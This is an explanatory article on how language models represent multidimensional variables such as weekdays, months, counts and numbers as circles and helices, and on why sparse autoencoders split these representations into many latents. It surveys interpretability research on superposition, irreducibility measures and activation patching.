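# Multidimensional variables in language models and why sparse autoencoders split them

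## What are directions, subspaces and sparse latents?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of one. To make a prediction, it computes long lists of numbers that encode information from the text so far, such as the language, the topic or the day of the week mentioned in the last sentence. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out which patterns in these numbers represent which information. Much of its work assumes that each piece of information has a single direction in the space of those numbers. But some variables, such as the day of the week, the month and various counts, seem to occupy small regions with two or more dimensions. Sparse autoencoders, a widely used tool for decomposing a model's numbers, tend to split each of these regions into many pieces.

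### Activations, directions and planes

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model holds at one layer for one token. Most of the activations discussed here come from the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer in a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's original embedding (its starting vector) and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection, does its computation and adds the result back. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

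There is no particular reason for any single coordinate of the stream to mean anything by itself. If someone rotated the stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Researchers therefore look for directions instead.

A direction is a vector v of length one. Projecting an activation x onto it means taking the dot product v·x, a single signed number that measures how far x extends along v. A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few directions. For example, two perpendicular directions u and v span a plane. Projecting x onto that plane takes two dot products and gives (u·x)u + (v·x)v, which removes the part of x perpendicular to the plane.

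Days of the week make a good running example. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found them arranged in order around a circle in layer 7 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, include them among the curved shapes they plot from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. The real points are noisy and the centre of the circle need not sit at zero, but an idealised version has seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius one:

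| Day | Angle | Along u | Along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Two signed coordinates identify each day, but along u alone, Tuesday and Sunday have the same value, as do Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday. Tilting the line by about 13 degrees gives each day a different value, but puts the days in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. A lookup table could still map each value to its day, but the circular order is lost. Half of the signal is lost too, because projecting seven evenly spaced points onto any line through the centre keeps exactly half of their total squared length.

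The circle also illustrates the difference between intrinsic dimension and subspace dimension. Its intrinsic dimension is one, because a single number, the angle, specifies any position on it, but its subspace dimension is two, because no line contains it. A closed loop that also bends out of the plane can need a subspace of three or four dimensions, while its intrinsic dimension stays at one. Such a curve or surface is usually called a "manifold", a term that Bhalla and colleagues admit is "partly convention" and "partly hope". Strictly speaking, seven points are not a curve, and whether the positions between them represent anything in the model is an empirical question.

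### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a sum

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₘvₘ

in which each vᵢ is a fixed direction, each fᵢ is the strength of one feature (some property of the text that the model tracks), and most of the fᵢ are zero on any given token. Engels and colleagues split this into two claims. The first is that every feature lies along a one-dimensional line. The second is that activations are sparse sums of features. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) gives a recent formal version, in which the directions come from an overcomplete dictionary, meaning one with more directions than the space has dimensions.

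The weekday circle contradicts the first claim but is largely compatible with the second, since we can replace the term fᵢvᵢ with a point in a small subspace and still add the features together. Chris Olah, who helped write an influential definition of the hypothesis, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the definition had conflated features being one-dimensional with features behaving linearly. For Olah, linear behaviour requires that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature changes its intensity but not its meaning. For example, lengthening a vector that points towards Tuesday makes it represent Tuesday more strongly, and it represents Wednesday only if its angle changes. Olah considers linear behaviour much more fundamental than one-dimensionality. If features didn't behave linearly, interpretability would be "back to the drawing board", whereas most existing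 work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change. Engels and colleagues agree on the terminology. Their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and non-linear only in the sense that this subspace is not a line.

A model can store more features than it has dimensions by placing them along nearly perpendicular directions, which is called superposition. Only as many directions as there are dimensions can be exactly perpendicular, but a high-dimensional space has room for vastly more that are nearly so. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic activations, notes that the expected overlap between two random directions (their cosine similarity) shrinks like one over the square root of the dimension. In 4,096 dimensions that is roughly 0.016. This slight overlap causes interference, where one active feature makes others look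 slightly active too. Sparse features, which are rarely active, seldom interfere with each other.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this happening in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse enough, it stored all five, spread around the plane. These features are independent and can be active together, whereas the weekdays are alternative values of one variable. The two cases look similar when plotted, so it takes a formal test of irreducibility to tell one two-dimensional feature from several packed into a plane.

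Superposition also makes it harder to read features out of an activation than to write them into it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, a condition on how features add up to an activation, from linear accessibility, a condition on the probes that recover those features. Features can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible.

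### Sparse autoencoders

If activations really are sparse sums, one can try to recover the directions from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained for this purpose. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form, which in slightly simplified notation is

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

x̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

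The first line is the encoder. It subtracts an offset b, multiplies by a matrix E, adds a bias a for each unit, and applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result, z, has one non-negative activation per latent, and there are usually many more latents than dimensions in x. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's decoder direction, a column of D, and adds up the results. The loss penalizes both reconstruction error and latent activity, and λ sets their relative weight. The decoder directions normally have length one, because otherwise training could lower the activity penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

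Ideally, SAE training would penalise the L0 count, the number of latents above zero. But that count jumps from one whole number to the next, so it gives gradient-based training no useful signal. The usual substitute is the L1 penalty ‖z‖₁, the sum of the activations, which makes the activations too small. Suppose that one latent points in exactly the right direction and should have activation 1. The SAE minimises (1 − z)² + λz, where λ is the weight of the penalty, and the minimum is at z = 1 − λ/2. Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage with a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest latents, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty. Another variant, JumpReLU, sets any latent below a learned threshold to zero. Google DeepMind used it for Gemma Scope, its open collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models.

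An SAE approximates sparse coding, an older technique that solves a separate optimisation problem for every activation. The SAE's encoder instead computes the code in one quick pass, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* points out that this code may not be the best available.

Because activations cannot be negative, a latent covers only a ray, so a signed coordinate needs two latents pointing in opposite directions. The weekday plane therefore needs four latents, along u, −u, v and −v. Tuesday would activate the u latent at 0.62 and the v latent at 0.78, and every day except Monday would need two active latents.

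The SAE could also give each day its own latent, with a decoder direction that points at that day. The Tuesday latent then has to stay inactive on Monday and Wednesday, whose points have a dot product of 0.62 with Tuesday's. The encoder can do this by multiplying the dot product by about 2.66 and subtracting about 1.66. The result is 1 on Tuesday, 0 on Monday and Wednesday, and negative on the other days, where ReLU sets it to 0. With seven such latents, one fires for each day and the reconstruction is perfect. This is as accurate as the four-latent version, but no single latent shows that the days form a circle.

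Two other SAE behaviors resemble this. The first is feature splitting, in which a feature that has one latent in a small SAE has several, more specific latents in a larger one. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Towards Monosemanticity*, after training SAEs of different sizes on a one-layer transformer. The SAE with 512 latents had one for base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). The SAE with 4,096 had three, of which one seemed to respond mostly to letters and another to digits, and the SAE with 16,384 had many more. Similarly, a small SAE might have one latent for day names where a larger one has seven.

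Feature absorption is more troublesome, because it leaves a latent that looks reliable but fails to fire on some tokens it should. It arises when one feature implies another. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives the example of a latent in a Gemma Scope SAE that fires on most tokens starting with "S" but not on the token "short". Another latent, specific to "short", fires there instead, and its decoder direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. The sparsity penalty favors this because only one latent has to be active instead of two. Chanin and colleagues also reproduced the effect with four synthetic features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they fired independently. When feature 1 could fire only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 did not fire whenever feature 1 was active. The weekday equivalent would be a latent for "name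 of a day" that fires on six days but not on Tuesday, because the Tuesday latent's decoder direction already includes some of the "name of a day" direction.

### Two meanings of "dense"

People use "dense" in two senses, which causes some confusion. A code is dense across coordinates if most of its entries are non-zero. Tuesday as (0.62, 0.78) is a dense code, while Tuesday as one active latent out of seven is sparse. A latent is dense across tokens if it is active on a large share of them, usually defined as more than 10 percent. The weekday plane is not dense across tokens, since few tokens relate to days.

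*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studies dense latents. Some of them track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, which is relevant on nearly every token. Dense latents tend to come in pairs with opposite directions, as expected, since a latent's activation can't be negative and representing both signs of a variable therefore takes two latents. To test whether dense latents were a training artefact, Sun and colleagues removed the subspace they span from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents, whereas removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents had no such effect. The density therefore seems to come from the model rather than the SAE.

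### Swapping one part of an activation

The standard way to test whether a model uses a circle that appears in a plot is activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention, since the plot alone does not prove it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt (the source) and saves some internal activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt (the base), overwrites the same activations with the saved ones, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Setting activations to zero would be cruder, because it destroys everything they carry, including that the text is English and that the question is about a place. A swap changes only what differs between the two prompts, so it cannot detect anything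 they share.

The swap can also replace just part of an activation. If P is the projection onto the weekday plane, the patched activation is x_base + P(x_source − x_base), which takes the day from the source and leaves the rest of the base activation unchanged. Suppose the base prompt asks for the day two days after Friday and the source prompt asks the same about Tuesday. If the model computes its answer from the plane, the swap should change the answer from "Sunday" to "Thursday". *Causal Abstraction* (2023) formally defines interchange interventions, including this version in rotated coordinates, and scores them by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the prediction based on the hypothesised variable. This example assumes the plane is already known; distributed alignment search, a supervised method, learns which subspace to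 swap.

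## When does a variable need more than one dimension?

Two numbers locate each weekday in its plane, and two numbers also locate a city on a map, but latitude and longitude seem to be two variables that happen to occur together. Engels and colleagues proposed a definition that uses the distribution of the points to distinguish a single two-dimensional variable from two variables that occur together.

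### Reducible and irreducible features

They define a feature as a function f that maps some set of inputs to vectors with a fixed number of coordinates. The feature is active on those inputs and has no value elsewhere. It is reducible if someone can rotate the axes and shift the origin so that the coordinates fall into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

- a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The feature is then separable. Latitude and longitude come close, although cities cluster on land. Any multivariate normal distribution qualifies exactly, because rotating the axes onto its principal components leaves independent coordinates.
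- a and b are never active on the same input. The feature is then a mixture. An example is dog breed with one coordinate per breed, since naming a breed activates its coordinate and leaves all the others at zero.

If no rotation and shift achieves either, the feature is irreducible.

Real activations are noisy and rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues also give two graded scores:

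S(f) = min I(a; b)

M_ε(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²])

The separability index S is the minimum, over all rotations, of I(a; b), the mutual information between a and b. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reveals about the other. Despite the name, a high S means that the feature is hard to separate.

The ε-mixture index, M_ε, is the largest fraction of points that can be brought close to zero by choosing a direction v and an offset c, where a point's position is v·f + c. "Close" is relative to the typical (root mean square) size of v·f + c, because otherwise a very short v would bring every point near zero. With ε = 0.1, the value Engels and colleagues use, a point counts if it lies within a tenth of the typical size. *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a set of reading notes, gives the example of a supposed two-dimensional feature that uses only its first axis on 60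 percent of tokens and only its second on the other 40 percent. Pointing v along the second axis then gives an index of about 0.6.

### Seven days encoded in two ways

Suppose all seven days are equally likely. A one-hot code gives each day its own dimension, so Monday is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), Tuesday is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and so on. Let v be the unit vector along Monday's dimension and let c be zero. Then v·f is 1 on Monday and 0 on the other six days. Its root mean square is √(1/7), about 0.38, so the cut-off is 0.038 and six of the seven values fall below it. The index is 6/7, about 0.86. It can't be higher, because for any v and c at least one value must be at least as large in magnitude as the root mean square.

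If the same seven days sit at the corners of a regular heptagon in a plane, as in the idealised weekday table, at most two of them can satisfy v·f + c = 0 exactly. The points that satisfy it form a line, and a line crosses the circle through the corners at most twice. The tolerance widens the line into a band, which could hold a third day if it were wide enough. The three days closest to lying on one line are neighbours, such as Sunday, Monday and Tuesday, and a band must be at least 1 − cos 51.4°, or 0.38, wide to hold them. With ε = 0.1, no band that touches the heptagon is wider than about 0.27, so no band holds more than two days and the index is 2/7, or 0.29.

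The heptagon isn't separable either. The mutual information between its two coordinates is lowest when one axis passes through a day, as u passes through Monday in the table. Each day then has a different v coordinate, so v determines u. Since u takes only four values, the mutual information is 1.95 bits, out of the 2.81 bits needed to specify a day. So the one-hot code is a mixture and the heptagon is irreducible, even though both encode the same variable.

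Irreducibility therefore depends on how a model lays out a variable as well as on the variable itself. An SAE that gives each day of the week its own latent converts an irreducible plane into a one-hot code, which is reducible. A circular layout can also be reducible. Four equally likely seasons spaced evenly around a circle form the corners of a square, and their two coordinates are independent when the axes run parallel to its sides.

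### A revised superposition hypothesis

With this definition, Engels and colleagues rewrite the sum from the linear representation hypothesis as

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … + Vₘfₘ

Each fᵢ is now a low-dimensional irreducible feature that is inactive on most tokens, and each Vᵢ is a matrix that maps it into its own subspace of the activations. The subspaces are nearly perpendicular, meaning that the dot product of unit vectors from two different subspaces never exceeds some small δ. A one-dimensional feature is a special case. The new hypothesis is compatible with the old sum, because Vᵢfᵢ can be expanded into separate coordinates, but it is stricter because it also requires that each fᵢ can't be broken down further.

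*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) uses a close variant in which each feature contributes ρ·v. The non-negative number ρ measures how strongly the feature is present, and v is a unit vector in the feature's subspace that encodes its value. In the ordinary one-dimensional hypothesis, each feature has a fixed v.

Engels and colleagues prove that the number of these subspaces that fit in an activation can grow exponentially with the activation's dimension, as it does for single directions. But in their lower bound, the exponent shrinks with the square of the features' dimension. If the true number is close to that bound, training would strongly favor storing each variable in as few dimensions as possible. Their upper bound is exponentially larger, though, so this remains a conjecture.

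### How clustering latents revealed the circles

To look for irreducible features without choosing them in advance, Engels and colleagues started from the decoder directions of trained SAEs. The search has three steps:

1. Group the decoder directions by cosine similarity, so that latents pointing in similar directions end up together.
2. For each group, run many activations through the SAE and rebuild them using only that group's latents. Discard any token on which none of those latents is active.
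3. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which points vary most, to the rebuilt activations. Then inspect the plots, or compute the two indices, for planes spanned by neighbouring components.

They divided about 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 groups using spectral clustering, a standard algorithm for cutting a network of similarities into parts. Their SAEs for Mistral 7B had 65,536 latents, too many for that algorithm, so they linked each latent to its two most similar neighbours, deleted links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each set of latents that remained connected as a group.

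Step 1 works only because SAEs fragment these variables. Suppose an SAE covered the weekday plane economically, with latents along u, −u, v and −v. Their cosine similarities would be 0 or −1, every link between them would disappear, and the search would miss the plane. With one latent per day, neighbouring latents are 51.4 degrees apart and have a similarity of 0.62, which is enough to join all seven in a ring. Five evenly spaced latents would have similarities of only 0.31 and fall apart again. (Real weekday latents may also share a component that raises these numbers.)

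Engels and colleagues expected an SAE to split an irreducible plane among more than two latents, because if only two spanned it, both would have to be active on most of its inputs, which the sparsity penalty discourages. They tested their search on synthetic data with two circles in perpendicular planes, and it recovered both almost exactly. But the search misses any variable that an SAE represents with a few perpendicular latents, so it can show that some multidimensional variables exist but is a poor way to count them.

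In GPT-2, the search found the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, it found the days and months again. Mistral's circle of days also has a "weekend" region between Saturday and Sunday, and its circle of months includes the seasons, with "winter" between December and January. Almost no other groups had an obvious meaning.

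The researchers identified the circles by eye and then checked them against the indices. When they ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 groups by S(1 − M_ε), days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. *Notes on Geometry Papers* reports that most groups have a separability index below 0.2 and a mixture index above 0.4. The agreement between the visual search and the indices is reassuring, but a person looking for circles in two-dimensional plots will mostly miss other shapes.

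*Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream SAEs* (Leask, Bussmann and Nanda, 2024) replicated the weekday result more directly, by applying PCA to the decoder directions of latents with high activations on days of the week. It also found patterns in how calendar latents split as SAEs grow.

### Why the shape is closer to a cone

The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components. Engels and colleagues call the first component an intensity direction, and it appears in the plots as the radius of the circle.

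A small model makes this clearer. Suppose that every weekday activation shares a component along a direction w, which means roughly "this is a day of the week", and that the whole feature can be stronger or weaker:

x = r(hw + cos θ·u + sin θ·v)

The angle θ encodes the day, r encodes the intensity, and h is the size of the shared component relative to the circle. At a fixed r, the points lie on a circle. As r falls to zero, the circle shrinks and moves down to the origin, tracing out a cone. Chris Olah derived the same geometry in the Anthropic update from the requirement that scaling a feature changes only its intensity. Under that requirement, every point on the shape must lie on a ray, and all the rays must meet at a common zero point.

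PCA ranks directions by variance. The variance along w is h² times the variance of r, and the variance along u or v is half the average of r². If r is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the intensity direction ranks first whenever h is larger than about 1.4. A plot of only the top two components would then show intensity against one coordinate of the circle, and would not look like a circle. Intensity also adds a dimension. The idealised week lies in a plane, but the week with intensity needs three dimensions, even though two numbers (the angle and the intensity) are enough to locate a point.

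Modell and colleagues removed intensity from Mistral's weekday and month reconstructions by rescaling them to length one, then plotted them in three dimensions. Both loops weave up and down through the third component, so neither is a flat circle. The original plots showed only the first two components, which hid this.

### Why a cyclic variable forms a loop

Modell and colleagues explain the shape by treating a feature as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between any two. For dates, the distance is the number of days between them, counted the shorter way around the year. They assume that each value corresponds to exactly one direction in activation space and that the correspondence is continuous. By basic topology, the directions then have the same overall form as the values, so a cycle of values becomes a closed loop and a range of values becomes a curve with two ends.

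They also assume that, when two values are close, the cosine similarity of their directions depends only on the squared distance d² between the values and falls as d² grows. The cosine is then approximately 1 − kd² for some constant k. For unit vectors, squared distance in activation space equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so a small step of size d in the variable becomes a step of about √(2k)·d in activation space. Adding up small steps gives their main theorem, that the length of any path along the loop is proportional to the length of the corresponding path through the values. The straight-line distance between two points on the loop need not be proportional to the distance between their values.

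The researchers tested this on an OpenAI model's text embeddings (vectors that summarise a whole text) of prompts such as "1st January". Estimated distance along the loop had a correlation of 0.97 with calendar distance. Years in GPT-2 fitted well only after the researchers replaced the ordinary distance between years with a logarithmic one. So the theory relates a shape to a notion of distance, but somebody still has to guess the right notion.

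Bending the circle into more dimensions may also help the next layer, which reads an activation through linear projections. A straight line cuts a flat circle into two arcs, so a linear threshold can select Saturday and Sunday, but it can't select Monday, Wednesday and Friday. If the loop winds through more dimensions, a linear threshold can select more combinations of days.

None of this explains why a model trained only to predict text would adopt the calendar's distances. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace them to how often words appear together. They study word embeddings, the vectors that simple models such as word2vec learn for each word from co-occurrence alone. Earlier work had shown that the dot products of these vectors approximate a table M, where

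M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / ½(P_ij + P_iP_j)

P_i is the probability of word i, and P_ij is the probability that words i and j appear near each other. M_ij is positive when the two words appear near each other more often than they would by chance.

For months, M_ij depends mostly on how many months apart i and j are. January and February co-occur about as often, relative to chance, as November and December. Shifting the calendar therefore leaves the table roughly unchanged. The principal components of any table with this symmetry are waves around the year. Since three months later and three months earlier count the same, the waves come in pairs of equal size, a cosine and a sine. The pair that completes one cycle a year gives month m the coordinates

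√λ₁·cos(2πm/12) and √λ₁·sin(2πm/12)

up to a common factor, where λ₁ is the strength of that wave in the table. These are the coordinates of a circle. In real text, co-occurrence decays roughly exponentially with separation, which makes the slowest waves the largest. The once-a-year pair therefore dominates and the first two components show a circle, while the faster waves make it bend in further dimensions. The same calculation thus offers an explanation for both the circles in the original plots and the bending that Modell and colleagues found.

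Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, rederived the result with more general mathematics and checked it on a 17-million-token sample of Wikipedia. Separation alone predicted the co-occurrence of individual month pairs with an R² of 0.87. The median step between months was 31 degrees in the once-a-year plane and 66 degrees in the twice-a-year plane, against predictions of 30 and 60.

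Karkada and colleagues removed every month–month entry, the direct evidence of how the months relate, from the co-occurrence table, and 1,000-dimensional embeddings still put the months in a circle in the right order. (They left out May, which has other meanings.) The circle remains because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" does the reverse. Each month's place in the year can be recovered from its relation to all these words, so removing the 144 entries has little effect.

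The proofs apply only to word embeddings. Karkada and colleagues found similar shapes in large language models, but a language model also adjusts its activations to context, which the theory doesn't account for. In their experiments, the representations of the months formed a more circular shape over successive layers when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month.

### Are these circles made of one-dimensional features?

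Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found the same circle in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, but the way it arose casts doubt on whether it is a two-dimensional variable. They trained a small autoencoder to compress and reconstruct lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia. Each word had its own on/off feature and its own direction. Overlap between directions, which the usual account of superposition treats as noise, helped when words tended to occur together. For example, the presence of "December" could help reconstruct "Christmas". The most efficient arrangement of the month directions was a circle.

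That arrangement depended on the network having few dimensions. In a version with twelve synthetic features correlated like months, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. Between six and ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with twelve, it represented each feature with its own direction, perpendicular to the others.

Prieto and colleagues call such on/off features presence-coding and contrast them with value-coding features, which represent quantities that the network computes with. Features of either kind can form a circle in a plot. For value-coding, they give the example of a network trained to add numbers on a clock face, whose training data contains no correlations that could produce a circle. The network represents the sine and cosine of angles. Its accuracy fell only from 100 to 94 percent when they removed everything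 except those coordinates, but fell to 3 percent when they removed just those coordinates.

One objection to multidimensional features is that the weekday circle may be just a family of one-dimensional features, one for each angle. Every angle defines a ray, and a probe for Tuesday needs only Tuesday's ray. Olah largely accepts this description, and calls a multidimensional feature something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional ones. But he replies that none of the rays is privileged. One SAE might learn seven of them and another thirty, while two coordinates describe them all. The subspace is still linear in Olah's sense, though it has more than one dimension.

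The reply is convincing for a continuous variable such as hue, but less so for the days of the week, because the seven day names do single out seven rays. The irreducibility indices cannot resolve this, because seven separate on/off features that never co-occur, spaced evenly around a plane, produce the same seven points as a single circular variable, and the same index of 2/7. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical. They considered another based on the effects of intervening on the subspace, but set it aside because it requires choosing a task first.

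Olah suggests distinguishing the two by whether the positions between days mean anything. Another criterion could be whether the model computes with the angle. Engels and colleagues found that interventions on the circle change the model's answers to calendar questions. However, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B does the sums with ordinary base-10 addition and converts the result back to a circle only in late layers.

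Part of the remaining dispute is about what "linear" means. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits *Toy Models of Superposition* with popularising the term "linear representation hypothesis" in machine learning, in a version where features are directions. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) instead defines a weak linear representation hypothesis that allows multidimensional components.

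*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that there is a family of linear representation hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same. This choice also matters for irreducibility, whose definition allows rotations and shifts but not stretching or skewing. For example, two independent features, each with a strength anywhere between 0 and 1, might use directions 60 degrees apart. Their sums fill a slanted parallelogram, which no rotation can turn into independent coordinates, so the pair counts as irreducible, even though skewing would separate it. Since superposition relies on directions that aren't quite perpendicular, a high separability index can come from the angle between two ordinary features as well as from a variable that needs both dimensions.

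## How are ordered quantities such as counts, dates and numbers encoded?

Days and months repeat, so a circle is a natural shape for them. Models often encode counts, years and plain numbers along curves through several dimensions too, even though these quantities don't repeat and the obvious encoding is a straight line, with larger values further along a single direction.

### What a straight line costs

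The trouble with a line is crowding. Suppose a model has to store 150 values as vectors no longer than 1. Here are four ways to do it, with the circles treated as closed loops to keep the arithmetic simple:

| Encoding | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| A line from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.013 |
| One circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Three equal circles, with the values going round once, twice and three times | 6 | 0.090 |
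| A separate direction for each value | 150 | 1.41 |

In the third row, each value has a position on each of the three circles. Together these positions trace a curve through six dimensions. Neighbouring values are nearly seven times as far apart on this curve as on the line, and they are still in order.

A model could instead make the line longer, but then the largest value would need a vector with a very large norm. Transformers also rescale activations before most computations, which would undo much of the lengthening.

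The three-circle curve uses five extra dimensions, and similarity no longer falls steadily with distance along it. Two values a quarter of the way round the curve from each other have a cosine similarity of −0.33. The similarity rises to 0 at a third of the way round, then falls back to −0.33 at halfway.

Karkada and colleagues extended their theory of word co-occurrence from months to ranges with two ends, such as years, which give a similar curve. The principal components are again waves, but the slowest now rises more or less from one end of the range to the other and the next is roughly U-shaped, so a plot of the two shows an arch. Faster waves add ripples to the curve. A linear probe can still read off the year by combining the waves, and each faster wave it includes makes the reading more precise. A linear probe can therefore succeed even when the values don't lie on a line.

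### Counting the characters in a line of text

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. Tokens vary in length and carry no character counts, so the model has to add up the characters since the last line break. It also has to infer the line width from earlier lines and work out whether the next word fits. In one prompt, the line had reached 42 of 50 characters and the next word, "aluminum", needed ten more with its space and full stop, so the model predicted a line break.

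The researchers rewrapped prose to widths between 15 and 150 characters and averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95 percent of the variance in these averages. In the first three components, the averages form a curve that resembles a helix. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985.

This curve is covered by ten sparse features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that describes several layers together. Each feature responds to a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65, and the ranges get wider as the counts get larger. At most counts two features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count falls between them. The sum of the ten features closely reproduces the curve, with slight kinks near each decoder direction. There are more features than the six dimensions of the subspace, but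 far fewer than 150. Crosscoders of different sizes learned similar ranges. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports similar hill-shaped responses in open models.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the subspace by setting it to zero. This hurt the model's predictions substantially only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the activation with its average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

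The curve also lets the model compare two counts. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, computes a query from the current token and a key from each earlier one. It attends most to the tokens whose keys have the largest dot product with the query. Here the query encodes the current character count i, and the key at an earlier line break encodes the line width k.

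If each were a single number, the dot product would be proportional to i × k. That grows steadily with the count and has no peak where the two match. But if they are angles θᵢ and θₖ on a circle, the head can rotate one of them by a fixed angle φ, and the dot product becomes

cos(θᵢ + φ − θₖ)

which is largest when the count is a fixed distance short of the width, whatever the width is. Adding faster circles sharpens the peak.

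Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate one curve against the other in this way. The output of a single head is ambiguous. One head, for example, gives similar outputs with 5 characters left and with 17. Several heads with different offsets resolve the ambiguity, and their outputs add up to a curve that represents the number of characters remaining. Two components capture 92 percent of this curve's variance, presumably because the model only needs to track the number over a short range.

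In its later layers, the model represents the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from those that don't. On real text, the boundary that the researchers derived from averages predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Numbers as a helix

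Arithmetic needs even finer distinctions, since an answer that is off by one is wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98 percent of them correctly. They modelled the activation for a number a as

h(a) = C·B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100]

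B(a) lists one linear coordinate and the position of a on four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a matrix, fitted by regression, that maps this list into activation space. With only one circle, the shape would be an ordinary helix. The researchers chose 2, 5 and 10 because these periods stood out in GPT-J's activations, and 100 because it was also strong and people write numbers in base 10. The list has nine entries, but the sine entry for period 2, sin(πa), is zero for every whole number a, so the shape needs at most eight dimensions.

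For 14, the linear coordinate is simply 14. The circles give the rest, shown here with the angles for 15 and 24:

| Period | Angle of 14 | Cosine and sine of 14 | Angle of 15 | Angle of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 1.00, 0.00 | 180° | 0° |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31, −0.95 | 0° | 288° |
| 10 | 144° | −0.81, 0.59 | 180° | 144° |
| 100 | 50.4° | 0.64, 0.77 | 54° | 86.4° |

The short periods separate 14 from 15 well but can't distinguish 14 from 24. If all four circles were the same size, 14 would be almost four times as far from 15 as from 24, ignoring the linear part. Short-period circles therefore improve resolution but don't preserve order, which has to come from the linear part and the slowest circle. In GPT-J the slower circles are larger, which helps preserve order. Still, more than 70 percent of GPT-J's wrong numeric answers to addition problems were off by exactly ten.

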